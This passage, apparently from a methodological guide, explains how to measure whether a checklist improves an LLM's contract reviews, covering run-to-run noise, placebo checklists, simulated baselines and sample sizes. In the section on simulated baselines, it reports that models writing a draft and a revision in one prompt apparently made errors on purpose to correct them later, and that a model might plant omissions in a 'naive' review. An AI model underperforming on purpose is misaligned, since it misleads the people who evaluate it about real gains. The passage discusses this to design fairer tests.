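Even under clean conditions, random variation can look like an effect. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three identical runs of an unchanged system on 51 tasks. The system passed 30, 30 and 31 tasks, but 20 of the tasks passed in some runs and failed in others.

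Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. For comparison, they repeatedly evaluated an unmodified copy of Qwen3-8B. When judged by one answer to each of 200 mathematics problems, this copy seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9, even at zero temperature. The main cause was how servers process requests in batches. In a separate test, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4. When they judged each problem by 128 answers instead of one, only one problem changed.

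Measuring the noise only once can also mislead. In one comparison, the unchanged model solved 7 of 25 competition problems that it had failed in all 128 earlier attempts. It got only one correct answer on each, so requiring two removed all seven and made the stricter rule look free of noise. But across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, about 6% of such problems passed the stricter rule. Four evaluations of the untrained model were too few for a stable estimate of this rate, but nine were enough.

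Noise can also mislead people who act on individual results. Zhang and Long selected cells in which skills seemed to lower scores, by an average of 55.6 points. In runs held back from the selection, the same cells lost only 6.9 points on average. They also tested a rule that skips a skill when the agent scores at least 80% without it. The rule seemed to add 2.65 points on the runs it had used to decide. It seemed to add 3.5 points even after they shuffled the "skill" and "no skill" labels, which removes any real effect. On held-back runs, it added 0.02 points.

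Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of passing a task, with or without the skill. It will pass three runs in a row without the skill 34% of the time (0.7³). When that happens, the rule skips the skill and records a score of 100%, although the agent would pass only 70% of future runs. If the agency uses its checklist only for contracts that seem to need it, it should use one set of reviews to choose those contracts and another to measure the gain.

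### Placebo treatments

A checklist makes the prompt longer and more formally structured, and either change could affect the review regardless of the content of its ten points. A *placebo*, a document of similar length and layout with no useful content, can separate these effects from the effect of the points.

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, used a placebo skill on 56 data-science tasks with nine model configurations. The placebo was about setting up office supplies and matched the real skill's length to within 1%. The pass rates were 68.3% with no skill, 67.5% with the real skill and 66.9% with the placebo. The 0.6-point difference between the two skills could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +3.4). A model wrote the real skills without human editing, so the result doesn't apply to skills written by experts.

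Huang warns that a placebo may not be harmless, since irrelevant instructions can also change what a model does. A badly made placebo can damage the task itself. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of prompts for repairing code, reports that the pilot version of its placebo had this defect. The corrected version kept the task and the layout and replaced only the block of facts.

A placebo can also show whether a model predicts a difference just because someone has mentioned a change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, asked eleven models to forecast a strategy game, then told them about an edit to the game and asked again. Some edits were placebos with little or no effect on the quantity being forecast. The models changed their forecasts as much for the placebos as for the real edits. The study tested game forecasts rather than reviews, but a model that reacted the same way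 to a useless checklist would report a gain that didn't exist.

### A direct test of simulated baselines

No published study seems to have had a model write both halves of a before-and-after comparison and then checked the "before" answers against independent runs on the same tasks. Christian and Mazor ran a similar check, but on one-word decisions, and the model did not write a second answer in the same response.

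The closest work on longer text is *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (2024), which compares having a model draft, criticise and revise a summary in three separate prompts with having it do so in one. Separate prompts gave better results, and some of the experiments suggested that with a single prompt the models made errors on purpose to correct later. If so, the agency's model might plant omissions in its naive review for the same reason. But the models tested are old, and a first draft isn't the same as an imitation of an untreated answer.

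The agency could run the missing experiment on its own contracts. The scores below are invented, and each is out of 100:

| Condition | What the chat asks for | Baseline score | Treated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated alone | A review, with no checklist present | 62 | – |
| Treated alone | A review that uses the checklist | – | 70 |
| Simulated baseline alone | Only a naive review, with the checklist present | 58 | – |
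| Both, naive first | A naive review, then an improved one | 45 | 72 |
| Both, improved first | An improved review, then a naive one | 51 | 70 |
| Both, neutral labels | Review A without the checklist, then review B with it | 55 | 71 |
| Both, placebo | A naive review, then an improved one, with a placebo checklist | 48 | 63 |

Each review comes from a new chat, except for the pairs that share one by design. The request for a naive review always uses the same wording, and the scorer gets all the reviews in random order.

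The true gain is the treated score minus the untreated score when each is run alone, which is 70 − 62 = 8. The usual prompt, which asks for the naive review first, gives a gain of 27, as in the earlier example. Of the 19 extra points, 17 come from its lower baseline.

When the model is asked to disregard the checklist, the simulated baseline alone scores 4 points below the real one. This difference combines the effects of leakage, overcorrection and any exaggerated response to the word "naive". Running a naive review with no checklist in the chat, as suggested earlier, would measure the effect of the word by itself.

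The naive review's score drops another 13 points, from 58 to 45, when the model must also write an improved review after it. Both conditions include the checklist, so this comparison isolates the effect of asking for the second review.

The naive review scores 6 points higher when it comes second. The model may be copying from the improved review, or it may have less reason to write badly once the improved review is finished. Checking both reviews for shared findings and phrases would help decide between these explanations.

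In this example, replacing the labels "naive" and "improved" with neutral ones raises the baseline from 45 to 55, so those two words account for 10 of the 17 points of baseline error.

A useless placebo checklist should produce no gain, so the 15 points here are an artefact if they exceed the noise. The agency should also test the placebo alone to confirm that it has no effect. Subtracting the 15 points from the 27 measured with the real checklist would leave 12 instead of 8, because a placebo contains no useful findings to leak and a model might exaggerate less when a checklist is obviously useless.

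The placebo is therefore hard to choose. A list about office supplies clearly has no bearing on the reviews, but the model may respond that the list is irrelevant instead of simulating an improvement. A list of things the untreated reviews always cover, such as the parties' names and the start date, would be more convincing.

To measure fidelity as well as averages, the agency should run the untreated condition at least twice, so that it knows how often two real reviews disagree.

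### How many contracts the test needs

Suppose the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. If it uses different contracts in each condition and about 60% of reviews pass, the variance of a single result is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The number of contracts in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.05² ≈ 1,500

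Using the same contracts in both conditions reduces this number, because differences in difficulty between contracts cancel out. For this paired design, Miller gives the formula

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²_A/*K* + σ²_B/*K*) / δ²

where δ is the gain to detect, *K* is the number of reviews of each contract in each condition, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances between repeated reviews in the two conditions. The remaining term, ω², measures how much the true gain differs from contract to contract.

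The robot tests, which had a pass rate of about 60%, imply a σ² of about 0.13 in each condition. If ω² is 0.02, an invented value at which the gain typically varies by about 14 points between contracts, the formula gives:

| Reviews of each contract per condition | Contracts needed | Total reviews per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 880 | 880 |
| 3 | 335 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 145 | 1,450 |

An agency should therefore use more contracts if it has plenty, and repeat its reviews if it doesn't. It needs at least 63 contracts no matter how many times it repeats the reviews, because repetition doesn't reduce ω².

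These numbers assume that the contracts are independent. If many come from the same template, the model will tend to pass or fail them together, and the results will be less certain than they look. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large.

Large errors take far fewer contracts to detect. With one review per contract and the same variances, about 76 contracts would be enough to detect a baseline error of 17 points. Comparing the measured gain with the true gain involves noise from four scores instead of two, so if the extra scores are equally noisy, the agency needs roughly twice as many contracts to detect an error of the same size. It should also decide in advance which comparison matters most, because testing all of them makes a false alarm more likely.

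### When a second session isn't available

If everything has to happen in one chat, the agency can ask for an ordinary review before it mentions the checklist or a comparison. That review is a real baseline, but the gain over it is then a measure of how much the checklist improves an existing review.

If there are several contracts, the model has to do all the untreated reviews before it sees the checklist. The earlier contracts and reviews are then in context for the later ones and may affect them. *Artificial Phantasia* (2025), a study of tasks that people usually solve with mental imagery, reports almost the same average for OpenAI's o3 in one long context (3.18) as in a new context for each item (3.11, *p* = 0.712). Contract reviews might differ, because the model could settle into a format or repeat an omission.

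Sometimes only a few real runs are possible. The agency could simulate baselines for 100 contracts and run real ones in new chats for a random 25 of them. The average difference between the real and simulated scores on those 25 estimates the baseline error, which the agency can add to the average of all 100 simulated scores. This correction will be rough, with a 95% margin of error of about 23 points either way if real and simulated reviews disagree on about a third of contracts. With a sample of 25, the agency can therefore detect a very bad simulation, but it can't confirm that a simulation is accurate enough to measure an 8-point gain.

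If no real run is possible, the agency can still use the two reviews as an illustration, which may help new staff see what kind of omission the checklist is meant to prevent. The agency should leave out the scores and describe the naive review as an example written by the model, not as what the model does without the checklist. Anthropic's skill-creator likewise drops the baseline when the model can't start subagents.
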